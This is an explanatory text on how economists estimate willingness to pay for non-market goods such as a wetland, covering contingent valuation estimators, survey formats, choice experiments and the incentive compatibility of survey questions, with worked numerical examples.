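Hanemann explains the inference with a population in which everyone would pay exactly $10. Everyone says yes to any cost below $10 and no to any cost above it, so researchers can infer that WTP is $10 even though nobody has stated a figure. In a real population WTP varies, so support declines gradually as the cost rises.

To turn that decline into an estimate, economists usually start from a random utility model, in which well-being has a part the researcher can observe and a part she can't. Take a respondent with income y. If developers drain the wetland, her well-being is:

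a₀ + by + ε₀

If the programme goes ahead at cost A, it is:

a₁ + b(y − A) + ε₁

Here b is the well-being she gets from another dollar, and a₀ and a₁ are the well-being a typical respondent gets from a drained and a protected wetland, respectively. The terms ε₀ and ε₁ cover everything about this respondent that the researcher doesn't know, such as a childhood spent beside a marsh. She knows her own preferences, so these terms are random only to the researcher.

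She votes yes if her well-being is at least as high with the programme as without it. Write α for a₁ − a₀ and η for ε₁ − ε₀. Her income cancels out, and she votes yes if:

α − bA + η ≥ 0

This is the same as saying that her WTP, (α + η)/b, is at least A.

The researcher now has to assume something about how η varies between people. The usual choice is the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Writing β for −b, this gives the logit model:

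Pr(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(α + βA)))

A computer finds the values of α and β that make the observed votes most probable. Since η averages zero, mean WTP is −α/β, a formula Hanemann published in 1984. The logistic distribution is symmetric, so −α/β is also the median, the cost at which half of the respondents would vote yes.

Because income cancels out, this simple version implies that rich and poor respondents have the same average WTP. Researchers can relax this by letting α depend on income, age or distance from the wetland.

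### A lower bound that needs no curve

The Turnbull estimator avoids assuming a particular curve. Suppose that 70% of respondents vote for the wetland programme at $20, 45% at $80 and 20% at $200. Then 20% of people would pay at least $200, 25% would pay between $80 and $200, and another 25% between $20 and $80. The remaining 30% would pay less than $20. The Turnbull estimator places each group at the bottom of its range:

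(0.20 × $200) + (0.25 × $80) + (0.25 × $20) + (0.30 × $0) = $65

In general, if Sₖ is the share voting yes at cost Aₖ, the estimate is the sum of Aₖ × (Sₖ − Sₖ₊₁) over all the costs, with the share above the highest cost set to zero. This is a lower bound on mean willingness to pay (WTP) if nobody's WTP is negative and people voted as they would if they really had to pay.

The bound depends on which costs the researcher chose. If she had also asked some people about $400 and 10% had said yes, the bound would have risen to $85 even though nobody's preferences had changed. Whitehead and colleagues therefore consider the bound suitable for damage claims, where a court may need a deliberately cautious figure, but less suitable as an estimate of average WTP.

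Sometimes more people say yes at a higher cost than at a lower one. The researcher then pools the respondents at the two costs and uses their combined share, repeating this until support never rises with cost.

### Textbook data and real data

Whitehead and colleagues compared six estimators on an exercise from a textbook on cost-benefit analysis. The project would buy poor farmland and let it return to wetland for migrating birds. There are ten costs, from $5 to $50, and the share of people willing to pay falls from 91% at the lowest to 2% at the highest. With 100 imaginary respondents at each cost, the fitted logit was:

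Pr(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(2.80 − 0.14A)))

Mean WTP is therefore 2.80 ÷ 0.14 = $20. The other five estimators gave between $18 and $21.

They then applied the same six estimators to 120 real data sets from the 51 studies. The last column of the table gives the averages for the 99 data sets in which the standard logit mean was not negative. The amounts are in different currencies and from different years, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful, and data sets with large currency amounts affect the averages more.

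| Estimator | How it works | Textbook data | Average in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnbull | Places each group at the bottom of its range | $18 | 332 |
| Adjusted Kriström | Joins the yes-shares with straight lines, then uses the slope of a single line fitted to all the votes to estimate the cost at which support reaches zero | $21 | 540 |
| Logit mean, −α/β | Finds the cost at which the fitted curve crosses 50% | $20 | 409 |
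| Truncated logit mean | Takes the area under the fitted curve at costs above zero | $21 | 617 |
| Logit median with logged cost | Finds the 50% point of a curve that rules out negative WTP | $18 | 547 |
| Linear probability | Takes the area of the triangle under a fitted straight line | $21 | 586 |

These estimators all lead to much the same conclusion on the textbook data, but on the real data the truncated mean is nearly twice the Turnbull bound. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a lower bound should be lower than an average. But the truncated mean is also about 50% higher than the standard logit mean, although both are supposed to measure average WTP.

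Part of the trouble is that, in real data, the share of yes votes does not fall smoothly as the cost rises. In 22% of comparisons between neighbouring costs, it did not fall at all, so the researchers had to pool the answers. Chance could explain many of these cases. The data sets averaged about 71 respondents at each cost, and with groups of that size the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If true support falls by only 5 points from one cost to the next, the survey will often show a rise.

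A more awkward problem is that the standard logit mean was below zero in 18% of the 120 data sets, which would mean the average respondent needed compensation to accept the improvement. The usual cause is the shape of the fitted curve, though a few people may dislike wetlands. If fewer than half of respondents say yes even at the lowest cost, the curve may cross 50% only at a cost below zero. The model then treats people who would pay nothing as if they would pay a negative amount.

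Researchers often respond by cutting off the negative part of the curve, which gives the truncated mean, (−1/β) × ln(1 + exp(α)). Whitehead and colleagues cite Haab and McConnell's objection that the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one. Truncation also raised the average estimate across all 120 data sets, from 234 for the standard mean to 1,100 for the truncated mean.

Many of the estimates were also imprecise. When the researchers allowed the margin of error to be wider on one side than the other, the 95% confidence interval for the standard logit mean included zero in 44% of the data sets. They found that such problems shrink as samples grow, but the average data set had only 433 respondents.

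### Why the mean depends on the top of the curve

Across the real data sets, an average of 23% of respondents still said yes at the highest cost left after pooling. Economists call this a fat tail. If these respondents meant what they said, they would pay at least that much, but the survey doesn't show how much more they would pay.

In the textbook data, only 2% say yes at $50. If those people would each pay $200, mean WTP would be just $3 higher than if they would pay exactly $50. If 23% had said yes at $50, the difference would be $34.50. The votes fit both assumptions equally well, so the estimate depends on how the estimator treats values above $50. The Turnbull estimator counts nobody as willing to pay more than the highest cost in the survey. A straight line reaches zero support at some higher cost, and a logit curve approaches zero without ever reaching it.

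Curves fitted to the logarithm of cost can have such long tails that mean WTP is infinite. Suppose that, at high costs, support halves whenever the cost doubles. The range from $2,000 to $4,000 is twice as wide as the range from $1,000 to $2,000 but has half the support, so it adds the same amount to mean WTP, as does every doubling after that. The total grows without limit, although the median may be modest.

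The same thing happened with Bishop and Heberlein's cheques, so careless answers to hypothetical questions cannot fully explain the problem. Hanemann reanalysed the 237 real offers, 105 of which hunters had accepted, and estimated a median selling price of $31 and a mean of $114. Bishop and Heberlein had estimated $63 from the same decisions. Selling prices may be especially prone to long tails, because a hunter can demand more for a permit than his income would allow him to pay.

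Researchers could instead report the median, which depends much less on the tail and is the highest cost that would win a majority vote. But cost-benefit analysis needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of households gives total WTP. The median and mean can support opposite decisions. In the invented survey with a Turnbull bound of $65, a tax of $80 would lose the vote, with 45% in favour. Yet if the 20% who said yes at $200 would pay an average of $600, mean WTP would be at least $145, and the programme would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

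A survey can shrink the tail by including costs so high that almost everyone says no, but a respondent may not believe that one wetland could cost her household $5,000. And if some people vote yes at any cost because they approve of conservation, raising the top cost will only raise the estimate.

Newer statistical methods solve some of the other problems. Faccioli and Moeltner (2024), in *Random Forests for Contingent Valuation*, use a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits respondents into small groups with similar characteristics. They use these groups to predict how likely each person is to say yes at each cost in the survey, then apply the Turnbull or Kriström calculation to each person separately. In a study of biodiversity on open land in the United Kingdom, the method ruled out negative WTP and showed how WTP differed between people, without assuming a logit curve. But the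 survey still has no votes above its highest cost, so any estimate of the tail rests on an assumption.

### How much to ask each respondent

A yes/no vote reveals very little about each person. If a respondent would pay at most $110 for the wetland programme and answers truthfully, what the researcher learns about her still depends on the format of the question.

| Format | What she does | What the researcher learns | Main weakness |
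|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | States the most she would pay | $110 | Many people don't answer, or don't know |
| Bidding game | Responds to rising or falling amounts until her answer changes | About $110 | The opening amount influences the last one |
| Payment card | Picks $100 from a list that continues with $150 | Between $100 and $150 | The amounts on the card may suggest what is reasonable |
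| Single yes/no | Says yes to $80 | At least $80 | Researchers need many more respondents |
| Double-bounded | Says yes to $80, then no to $160 | Between $80 and $160 | The first amount can affect the second answer |

An open-ended question asks people to put their own figure on something like a wetland, which few of them have ever had to do. Hanemann considered it "psychologically impossible" to get an exact value from someone for such a thing, but thought people could more reliably say whether they would pay at least a given amount. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) adds that open-ended questions do not give respondents an incentive to answer truthfully.

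Payment cards make the task easier by listing amounts. Carson and Czajkowski report in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* that the format performs well in a variety of settings and is the only one still widely used that does not ask respondents to choose between options.

A double-bounded question follows the first vote with a second, at a higher cost if the respondent said yes and a lower cost if she said no. If respondents treat the two questions alike, the researcher can estimate WTP more precisely from the same number of people. But someone who has just agreed to $80 and then hears $160 may suspect that the price went up because she said yes, and refuse on principle. Someone who has refused $80 and then hears $40 may hold out for a better offer. Whitehead and colleagues warn that the extra precision comes with a risk of bias.

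Hanemann saw this as a general trade-off. Pressing respondents for finer answers gives researchers more statistical information from each person, but makes the answers more likely to be meaningless. Larger samples are the safest way to get precision, because each respondent still makes only one simple decision, but they are expensive.

The survey costs even more if a government wants to compare several versions of the programme, for example with different areas of wetland or numbers of birds. Carson and Czajkowski note that separate samples, each voting on a single version, could in principle supply all the information that more elaborate questions do. Asking the same people to vote several times, changing both the programme and its stated cost, is much cheaper. Whitehead and colleagues cite a study of forest pest control by Giguere, Moore and Whitehead, in which single votes did not show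 significantly higher WTP for larger programmes, but a series of votes did. Repeated voting works only if respondents judge each version separately, without wondering how one vote might affect the next offer.

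## Choice experiments: inferring values from repeated trade-offs

The government may not yet have decided how much of the wetland to buy or whether to let visitors in. To help it decide, economists can use a choice experiment to estimate what each feature of the programme is worth. They use a few thousand choices among different versions of the programme to estimate how much weight people give to each feature, including cost. They then divide the weight on each of the other features by the weight on cost to get its value in dollars.

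### From transport and marketing to the environment

The economist Kelvin Lancaster argued in 1966 that people value goods for their characteristics, much as Rosen's later model of house prices assumes. In 1974, Daniel McFadden introduced a statistical model, the conditional logit, that extends the yes/no logit to choices among three or more options.

OECD's *Discrete choice experiments* credits Louviere, Hensher and Woodworth with developing the method in the early 1980s for research on transport and marketing. Environmental economists took it up in the 1990s. Carson and Czajkowski date the first environmental paper to 1990, when Carson, Hanemann and Steinberg studied fishing for Kenai king salmon. The paper that caught the field's attention was published in 1994 by Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, who had asked each respondent to make 16 choices among three options. At the time, this seemed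 "an impossible amount of data" to collect.

### A choice card for the wetland

A respondent might see this card:

| | Programme A | Programme B | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland protected | 300 hectares | 500 hectares | None |
| Bird species in the area | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Public access | Yes | No | No |
| Cost to your household each year | $60 | $90 | $0 |

She picks one column and moves on to the next card, where the two programmes have different areas, species, access and costs. The last column, the status quo, stays the same. Without that option, people who would rather keep their money would have to choose a programme they didn't want, and the researcher could not tell what the programmes were worth to them.

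Choosing the attributes takes a lot of work. *Using a choice experiment to estimate the non-use values of wetlands* (Birol and Koundouri, 2005) examines Cheimaditida, a wetland in north-west Greece. The research team consulted ecologists, hydrologists and economists, then held focus groups to find out what mattered to the public and which words people understood. They chose four wetland attributes, which were biodiversity, the area of open water, opportunities for research and education, and jobs for local people in environmentally friendly work. The 407 surveys, from ten Greek cities and towns, showed that people who did not use the wetland placed a positive value on all four.

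### Choosing which cards to show

Suppose the researcher wants to try three areas, three numbers of species, access or no access, and three costs. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible programmes and 54 × 53 ÷ 2 = 1,431 possible pairs. Nobody would answer 1,431 cards, so the researcher has to select some of them, and this selection is called the experimental design. *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2025) works through a medical example of the same size.

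Early researchers used orthogonal designs, in which the levels of each attribute are uncorrelated with those of the others. If every large wetland programme were also expensive, nobody could tell whether people who rejected one disliked its size or its cost. The OECD gives an example in which 9 of 27 possible options are enough to estimate the separate effects of three attributes. With the smaller set, the researcher cannot estimate some or all of the interactions between attributes, such as whether people value access more when the wetland is larger. In a study of nuclear power in Italy, Contu, Strazzera and Mourato reduced 576 possible scenarios to 64 pairs and divided these into eight blocks, so that each respondent answered only eight cards.

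Orthogonal designs are statistically best for linear models, but choice probabilities are not linear. Such designs can also include cards on which one programme is both worse and more expensive than the other. Nearly everyone will make the same choice on these cards, so the researcher learns very little from them. Many researchers now have a computer search for a set of cards with a low D-error, a number that summarises how imprecise the estimated weights will be. D-error is calculated from the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, so it reflects both how uncertain each weight is and how hard the weights are to tell apart.

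To calculate the D-error, the researcher needs a rough idea of the weights before running the survey meant to estimate them. She can get one from earlier studies or a pilot survey. A Bayesian design averages the D-error over a range of plausible weights, and Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments*, consider this good practice. They also warn that a design tuned to one statistical model may work badly if people choose in some other way.

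### From choices to dollars

Suppose a conditional logit model gives weights of 0.6 for each 100 hectares, 0.03 for each bird species, 0.4 for public access and −0.02 for each dollar of annual cost. It also gives a weight of 0.5 to having no programme. This status quo constant captures people's reasons for choosing the last column other than the attributes on the card.

Another 100 hectares adds 0.6 to well-being and another dollar of cost takes away 0.02, so:

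marginal WTP = 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = $30 per 100 hectares

In the same way, each species is worth $1.50 and public access is worth $20. The researcher can also compare attributes without money. Here access is worth as much as 67 hectares, since 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. Swallow, in *Real-payment choice experiments*, describes a study in which people paid real money to conserve wetlands. The average respondent accepted a parcel 19 acres smaller in exchange for full public access.

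To predict choices on the card, the researcher adds up the weights, counting only species above the 20 that would remain anyway:

Programme A: (3 × 0.6) + (20 × 0.03) + 0.4 − (60 × 0.02) = 1.6

Programme B: (5 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.03) − (90 × 0.02) = 1.5

No programme: 0.5

The conditional logit model then gives the probability that a respondent chooses A:

Pr(A) = exp(1.6) ÷ [exp(1.6) + exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)] = 4.95 ÷ 11.08 = 0.45

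About 45% of people should choose A, 40% B and 15% neither.

The value of the whole of Programme A is the difference in well-being between having it for nothing and having no programme, divided by the weight on a dollar:

(1.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5) ÷ 0.02 = $115 a year

If the researcher leaves out the status quo constant, the value is $140. The $25 difference depends on whether reluctance to leave the status quo counts as a real preference.

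### Letting people differ

The conditional logit model gives everyone with the same observed characteristics the same weights, which can produce odd predictions. Suppose the researcher adds a Programme C that is identical to B. B's supporters would presumably divide between B and C, leaving A with its 45%, but the model cuts A's share to 32% because a new option never changes the odds between the existing ones. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is unrealistic when some people care mainly about large areas and others mainly about access, since a second large programme would draw most of its support from the first.

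A mixed logit model lets the weights vary from person to person. The researcher assumes a distribution for each weight, such as a normal curve, and estimates its average and spread. If a respondent answers eight cards, the probability of her whole series of choices is:

∫ P₁(β) × P₂(β) × … × P₈(β) × f(β) dβ

Here β is one possible set of weights, P₁(β) is the probability of her first choice if those are her weights, and f(β) describes how common those weights are. A computer approximates the integral by averaging over many random draws of β. The same β applies to all eight cards, so the model accounts for eight answers from one person containing less information than one answer from each of eight people. The OECD warns that researchers who treat all the answers as independent overstate how much they have learned.

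In a latent class model, people instead fall into a few groups, each with its own weights. The researcher doesn't know who belongs to which group, but estimates the groups' sizes and weights together. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of 0.9 for each 100 hectares and the other 40% have 0.15, while everyone has the same cost weight. The first group would pay $45 per 100 hectares and the second $7.50. Average WTP is still $30, but if everyone had to pay $20 for an extra 100 hectares, the second group would be worse off.

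### Preference space and WTP space

Average WTP is harder to estimate when the cost weight varies too, because each person's WTP is then a ratio of two varying numbers. With an area weight of 0.6, a cost weight of 0.02 gives a WTP of $30, while 0.002 gives $300 and 0.0002 gives $3,000. A few people who hardly respond to cost can dominate the average, and for some distributions of the cost weight the average does not exist.

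In 2005 Train and Weeks compared the usual approach with one that avoids the ratio. With area in hundreds of hectares, the same preferences can take two forms:

0.6 × area − 0.02 × cost = 0.02 × (30 × area − cost)

Economists call the left side preference space and the right side WTP space. On the right, the researcher estimates the $30 directly, so she can choose a sensible distribution for it.

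Many researchers have since treated the two as rival models and compared their fit. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, lists four studies in which preference space fitted better, four in which WTP space did and one with mixed results. He argues that these studies were really comparing different assumptions about how preferences vary. If the weights don't vary randomly, the two forms are the same model, with identical fit, WTP and standard errors. The same is true of latent class models, unless one class ignores cost completely, because calculating that class's WTP would mean dividing by zero.

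The two forms can differ when the weights follow continuous distributions. Researchers often assume that the quantities they estimate vary independently. In preference space, this implies that people who are more sensitive to cost have lower WTP, whereas in WTP space it implies that they also care more about the wetland's area. Hess shows that if all the weights are lognormal and the researcher lets them correlate freely, the two forms are again the same model.

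The assumption can matter a lot. Suppose the cost weight is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and varies independently of the area weight. If the average weights are still 0.6 and 0.02, average WTP is $82 per 100 hectares instead of $30. Hess's argument resolves the dispute about the two spaces, but researchers still have to choose a distribution. The cards rarely show costs high enough to reveal what the least cost-sensitive people would pay, so researchers have to assume the shape of the top of the WTP distribution, as they do in contingent valuation.

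### People who always choose the status quo

In the Italian study, 23% of respondents rejected nuclear power on every card. The status quo constant was worth €751 a year, more than twice the €338 households would give up to have a plant 200 kilometres away instead of 20.

The constant was even more important when Barr and Mourato asked 317 Tanzanian fishers about payments for accepting limits on fishing. According to the OECD, 30% of the fishers chose the status quo on all six of their cards. The model implied that a fisher would need $12.70 a week to accept any change at all, but only $1.60 more for the mildest scheme, which closed a tenth of the fishing grounds. The constant therefore made up almost 90% of the payment needed for that scheme.

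The fishers may have disliked any official interference or doubted that the payments would arrive, and the constant would be the same in either case. *Choice experiments in non-market value analysis* (Koemle and Yu, 2020) reviews studies that tried to separate such motives. In a survey about German forests, Meyerhoff and Liebe found that people with protest attitudes chose the status quo more often, with some evidence that people who found the task too complex did too. In a study of water services in Switzerland, Lanz and Provins found that satisfaction with the existing service helped predict who always chose the status quo, while protest attitudes did not. But they also found that a fuller description of the status quo made people choose it less often.

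Satisfaction is a good reason to include the constant when calculating a programme's value, but the effect of the description suggests that part of the constant comes from the questionnaire. Reporting both $115 and $140 for Programme A would show how much the estimate depends on including the constant.

### Ignored attributes and the range of costs

The logit calculation assumes that respondents weigh every attribute on the card, but some may save effort by looking only at, say, the species and the access. Economists call this attribute non-attendance, and its effect on values depends on which attribute people ignore. If 30% of respondents ignored cost, the average cost weight would shrink from −0.02 to −0.014, and the estimated value of 100 hectares would rise from $30 to about $43 (0.6 / 0.014). If 30% ignored area instead, the average area weight would fall from 0.6 to 0.42, and the estimate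 would fall to $21. A fitted model would not average the weights in exactly this way, but the errors would go in the same directions.

Researchers can ask people which attributes they ignored, or estimate a latent class model in which some groups give certain attributes zero weight. Neither method is very dependable, since someone who cares a little about cost may make the same choices as someone who ignores it. In *Single-Choice, Repeated-Choice, and Best-Worst Elicitation Formats*, Petrolia, Interis and Hwang (2015) used the second method in surveys about restoring habitats on the US Gulf coast. The estimated shares of people ignoring attributes differed significantly between question formats, and were inconsistent even across surveys with the same format. Any correction based on such shares is likely to be unstable too.

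The range of costs shown can also affect estimated WTP. Suppose respondents judge a cost by whether it is low, middling or high compared with the others they have seen. If the researcher doubled every cost, from $30, $60 and $90 to $60, $120 and $180, respondents would make the same choices. The estimated weight per dollar would halve to −0.01, and WTP per 100 hectares would double to $60. If respondents cared about the actual dollars, WTP would stay at $30. Researchers can test for this effect by showing different cost ranges to separate random samples.

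Some evidence suggests that people don't always treat cost simply as money lost. Petrolia and colleagues cite Day and Prades, who found that certain price sequences significantly changed how likely people were to choose a given option. Mariel and colleagues describe a study by Meyerhoff and others in which respondents who saw four or five programmes alongside the status quo seemed more likely to take a high cost as a sign of quality. That would make cost appear to matter less than it does, and so raise every WTP estimate.

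### Learning and fatigue

Respondents seem to tire less quickly than many researchers fear. Mariel and colleagues report that Czajkowski and others gave people 26 cards and found no clear signs of fatigue. Meyerhoff and others gave separate groups 6, 12, 18 or 24 cards, and could not conclude that people with more cards were more likely to abandon the survey. Adding attributes did not seem to make answers less consistent either, but the researchers had mostly split existing attributes, for example by dividing biodiversity into forests and other landscapes. Entirely new attributes might burden respondents more.

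Respondents may change how they answer over a series of choices even if they stay alert. McNair, Bennett and Hensher, cited by Petrolia and colleagues, compared a single yes/no choice with a series. Answers to the single question differed from later answers in the series, but not significantly from the first. Holmes and Boyle found that the last answer in a series was more informative than earlier ones, which suggests that people learn what they want or how to do the task. But Scheufele and Bennett point out that people may also be learning to answer strategically. Randomising the order of the cards keeps the effect of a card's position from being confused with the effects of its attributes, but it doesn't show which answers are closest to the truth.

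### Comparison with a single vote

Petrolia and colleagues tested what researchers gain and lose by asking more questions. They surveyed 2,334 households about programmes to restore oyster reefs or salt marshes, which would improve water quality, flood protection and fisheries, and increase the number of wading birds. Some households saw one card with two programmes and the status quo, and others saw four cards of this kind. A third group saw one card and chose both the best and the worst option.

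The estimated values of the separate benefits were similar in all three groups, but they were far less precise when people made only one choice. People who saw four cards also chose one of the programmes more often, which raised the estimated value of a whole programme and made it less clear what a programme was worth.

Strategic answers are one possible reason. People have weaker incentives to be truthful in a series of choices than in a single vote, because one answer might affect several outcomes. Carson and Czajkowski expect respondents to answer strategically mostly to influence the price or whether any programme goes ahead, so the distortion should appear mainly in the cost weight and the status quo constant. Under strong assumptions, the estimated values of separate attributes can be right even when the estimated total is wrong.

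The total may also be wrong because the parts overlap. The calculation for Programme A adds $90 for the land, $30 for the birds and $20 for access. If people want the land protected mainly because birds live there, some of the $30 may already be in the $90. In choice experiments for London Underground and London Buses described by the OECD, passengers valued packages of improvements at less than the sum of their components. Foster and Mourato's choice experiment on charitable services in the United Kingdom gave a significantly higher total than a parallel contingent valuation survey.

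Choice experiments and contingent valuation sometimes agree. He, Dupras and Poder (2016) used both to value wetlands in southern Quebec for wildlife habitat, flood control, water quality and climate regulation, and the two sets of estimates were statistically compatible. Because the methods can also disagree, a government choosing among many versions of a programme could use a choice experiment to pick the most promising one, then ask a new sample to vote on that version alone.

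## When a truthful answer serves the respondent

Someone who wants the wetland saved might exaggerate what she would pay for it, and someone who fears a new tax might claim not to care. Samuelson expected people to misstate their wishes in this way, and many economists concluded that they could ignore surveys about public goods. In a draft paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina call it a mistake to equate strategic behaviour with lying. A strategic answer is the one that serves the respondent best, and for some questions that is the truthful one. Economists call such questions incentive compatible.

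Economists treat a survey as a game to work out which questions make a truthful answer serve the respondent. Respondents choose their answers, and a government agency then decides what to do, perhaps partly because of those answers. A respondent's best answer depends on how she thinks the agency will use it.

### Surveys with and without consequences

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, restate and extend an argument they published in 2007. A survey is consequential for a respondent if she thinks her answers might influence a decision and she cares how that decision turns out. She then has a reason to give whichever answer makes her preferred outcome more likely, whether or not it is true. If she thinks her answers will have no influence, or doesn't care about the decision, every answer leaves her equally well off. She then has no reason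 to prefer a truthful answer to a false one, so economic theory cannot predict what she will say.

Carson and Groves therefore dismiss experiments that compare real payments with answers that participants know will have no effect. They call such tests "completely useless" for judging consequential surveys. This goes too far if many respondents to real surveys doubt that anyone will act on their answers, because the experiments would then describe those respondents quite well. Carson and Groves think such doubt is implausible, since nobody would pay for a survey the agency was clearly going to ignore. But the theory depends on what each respondent believes, which researchers can only ask about.

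### A single vote on a compulsory payment

Suppose the government will either protect the wetland and tax every household $80, or do neither. A respondent who would pay at most $110 would be $30 better off with the programme. She doesn't know how other people will vote or how much weight the government will give the survey. She believes only that her voting yes might make the programme more likely and cannot make it less likely.

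Write q(R) for the probability that the programme goes ahead if R people vote yes. If R other people vote yes, her own yes changes her expected well-being by:

[q(R + 1) − q(R)] × [U(programme) − U(no programme)]

The first bracket is never negative, and for her the second is positive, so voting yes can help her and cannot hurt her. For a neighbour who would pay at most $50, the second bracket is negative, so he should vote no. This holds for any value of R, so neither has to guess what others will do.

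Vossler and Evans (2009), in *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, give four conditions for this result:

- the survey asks for a yes or no on a single proposal, and there is no other way to get what it offers;
- the respondent cares about the outcome;
- the government can make her pay;
- more yes votes never make the programme less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

The vote does not have to be binding. In one version of their model, the agency adds its own votes to the respondents'. Answering truthfully is still the best strategy unless a respondent is certain that the agency's votes will decide the outcome.

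The result fails if a no vote might bring a better offer. If the respondent expects the government to come back with the same programme for $50, rejecting the $80 version could leave her $60 better off instead of $30. She may also disbelieve the stated cost and, as Carson, Groves and Machina warn in their draft, replace it with her own guess. If the stated cost is $20 but she expects to pay $150, she will honestly vote no, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that she would not pay $20.

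When researchers remove these doubts, most people vote in their own interest. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, pooled four laboratory studies in which the "public good" was a cash payment. Each participant knew what she would receive and pay if the group voted for it. Of 603 votes, 556 (92%) matched the participant's interest. Most errors occurred when little money was at stake, although one group of students in Northern Ireland often voted against their own interest with $2 at stake. Unlike these participants, people asked to value a wetland rarely know exactly what it is worth to them.

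### Questions that reward a false answer

Without a compulsory payment, a truthful answer may no longer serve the respondent. Suppose a charity asks whether she would give $50 to help buy the wetland, for which her WTP is $30. Saying yes costs her nothing and may persuade the charity to launch an appeal. Once the appeal begins, she can give nothing and hope that others pay. The survey then records $50 and the charity receives $0. Attributing the whole $50 gap to hypothetical bias would be a mistake, because $30 of it comes from free riding.

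Carson and Groves apply similar reasoning to consumer products. Someone who might want a new product gains by saying she would buy it, because she can decide later. If the product is already on sale, she gains by seeming more sensitive to its price than she is, because the seller may then lower it. They report that surveys tend to err in both directions.

An open-ended question can lead respondents to misreport in different ways because they have to guess how the agency will use the amounts. Suppose a respondent expects the programme to cost each household $50. If it is worth only $30 to her, she would lose $20, so her best answer is usually $0, which does most to discourage the agency. If it is worth $110 to her, her best answer depends on how she thinks the agency will use the answers. If it will add them up to decide whether to charge everyone $50 and go ahead, she should name a huge sum,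 such as $500. If it will use them to set the tax, she might do better to say $20.

This could explain why so many people answer $0 to open-ended questions, although some may place no value on the good. Carson and Groves suggest that payment cards reduce the problem. A list of amounts makes respondents less sure of the cost, which usually raises their best answer towards their true WTP.

With three or more options, even a compulsory payment does not guarantee honest answers. Suppose the government will adopt a large programme, a small one or none, depending on which gets the most votes. After paying the tax, the respondent would gain $40 from the large programme but lose $20 from the small one, which she thinks would not save the birds. Among the other respondents, 40 choose the small programme, 40 choose no programme and 10 choose the large one. If she votes for the large programme, the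 other two options remain tied, and deciding between them by coin toss gives her an expected loss of $10. If she votes for no programme, it wins and she loses nothing. She therefore does best to vote for her second choice, which makes the large programme look less valuable to her than it is.

Carson and Groves note that answering truthfully would be the respondent's best strategy if she had no idea which options other people favoured, but respondents often have some idea. Strategic votes are also hard to detect. They violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because this respondent would choose the large programme over no programme if the small one were not available. But researchers usually attribute such violations to differences in taste and fit a mixed logit model, so they may mistake strategy for preference.

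### A series of votes

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, worked out when a respondent should answer a whole series of questions truthfully. In their model, each card asks her to vote for or against one project, and she knows in advance what all the cards will be. As with a single vote, she must care about the outcome and the government must be able to make her pay. More yes votes for a project must never lower its chances and must sometimes raise them. They add three conditions:

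- at most one project can go ahead;
- each card matches a policy that the government might adopt, including its cost;
- a vote on one project cannot change any other project's chances.

To prove that truth is then the best strategy, they compare a truthful set of votes with any other set. Write ΔPₖ for the change in project k's probability when the respondent switches from the truthful votes to the others. Uₖ is her well-being if project k goes ahead, and U₀ is her well-being if nothing does. Whatever probability the projects gain or lose in total comes from or goes to the status quo, so if there are K projects her expected well-being changes by:

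ΔP₁(U₁ − U₀) + ΔP₂(U₂ − U₀) + … + ΔP_K(U_K − U₀)

If the respondent prefers a project to the status quo, changing her truthful yes to a no cannot raise its chances, and if she likes it less, changing her truthful no to a yes cannot lower them, so she cannot gain from either change. Any project on which she still votes truthfully has the same chances as before, because her other votes do not affect it. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or negative, and no combination of false votes can leave her better off than voting truthfully.

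The proof fails if a vote on one project affects another project's chances. Suppose a respondent sees one card with wetland protection priced at $60 and a later card with the same protection at $90. She would pay up to $110, so her truthful answer to both is yes. But if her second yes makes the government 10 percentage points more likely to charge $90 instead of $60, it costs her an expected $3. She is better off voting no, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that her WTP is below $90.

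Limiting the vote to one project matters because projects can be substitutes. Someone who would pay $80 for either of two similar wetlands may not want to pay $160 for both, so her best vote on one depends on whether she expects the other to go ahead.

Researchers can satisfy these conditions in a laboratory by rolling a die to choose one card and counting only the votes on that card. Carson and Groves doubt that survey respondents would believe a similar promise, because the agency would be throwing away most of the information it had collected. Questionnaires usually say only that policymakers will see the results. A respondent may reasonably expect officials to combine the answers into a policy that was on none of the cards, at a cost that nobody mentioned. Votes on different cards could then affect the same policy, and each vote could affect more than one.

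Vossler and colleagues proved that truth is the best strategy when their conditions hold, but not that people will lie whenever a condition fails. In their field experiment in Quebec, answers to an advisory survey were statistically indistinguishable from binding votes once the researchers excluded people who saw at most a weak chance of influencing policy. In theory, any chance above zero should have been enough to make truth the best strategy.

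### Choice-matching and the Warsaw solar panels

If a government has no plans to protect the wetland, researchers cannot honestly tell respondents that their answers may decide its fate. Choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and two colleagues proposed in 2019, gives respondents another reason to be truthful. It links the hypothetical question to a second question with real money at stake. The researcher groups people who gave similar answers to the hypothetical question, and a respondent's payoff from the second question may depend on how others in her group answered it. If people who agree on the hypothetical question also tend to agree on the second, she should answer the hypothetical question truthfully so that she is grouped with people like herself.

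Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tested this in early 2021 with an online survey of Warsaw taxpayers aged 40 or under. They first asked everyone to divide 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests, and promised to carry out the decisions of three respondents chosen at random. They then described a programme to put solar panels in public places such as stations and parks, and asked an open-ended question about the most each respondent would pay in extra tax every year for five years.

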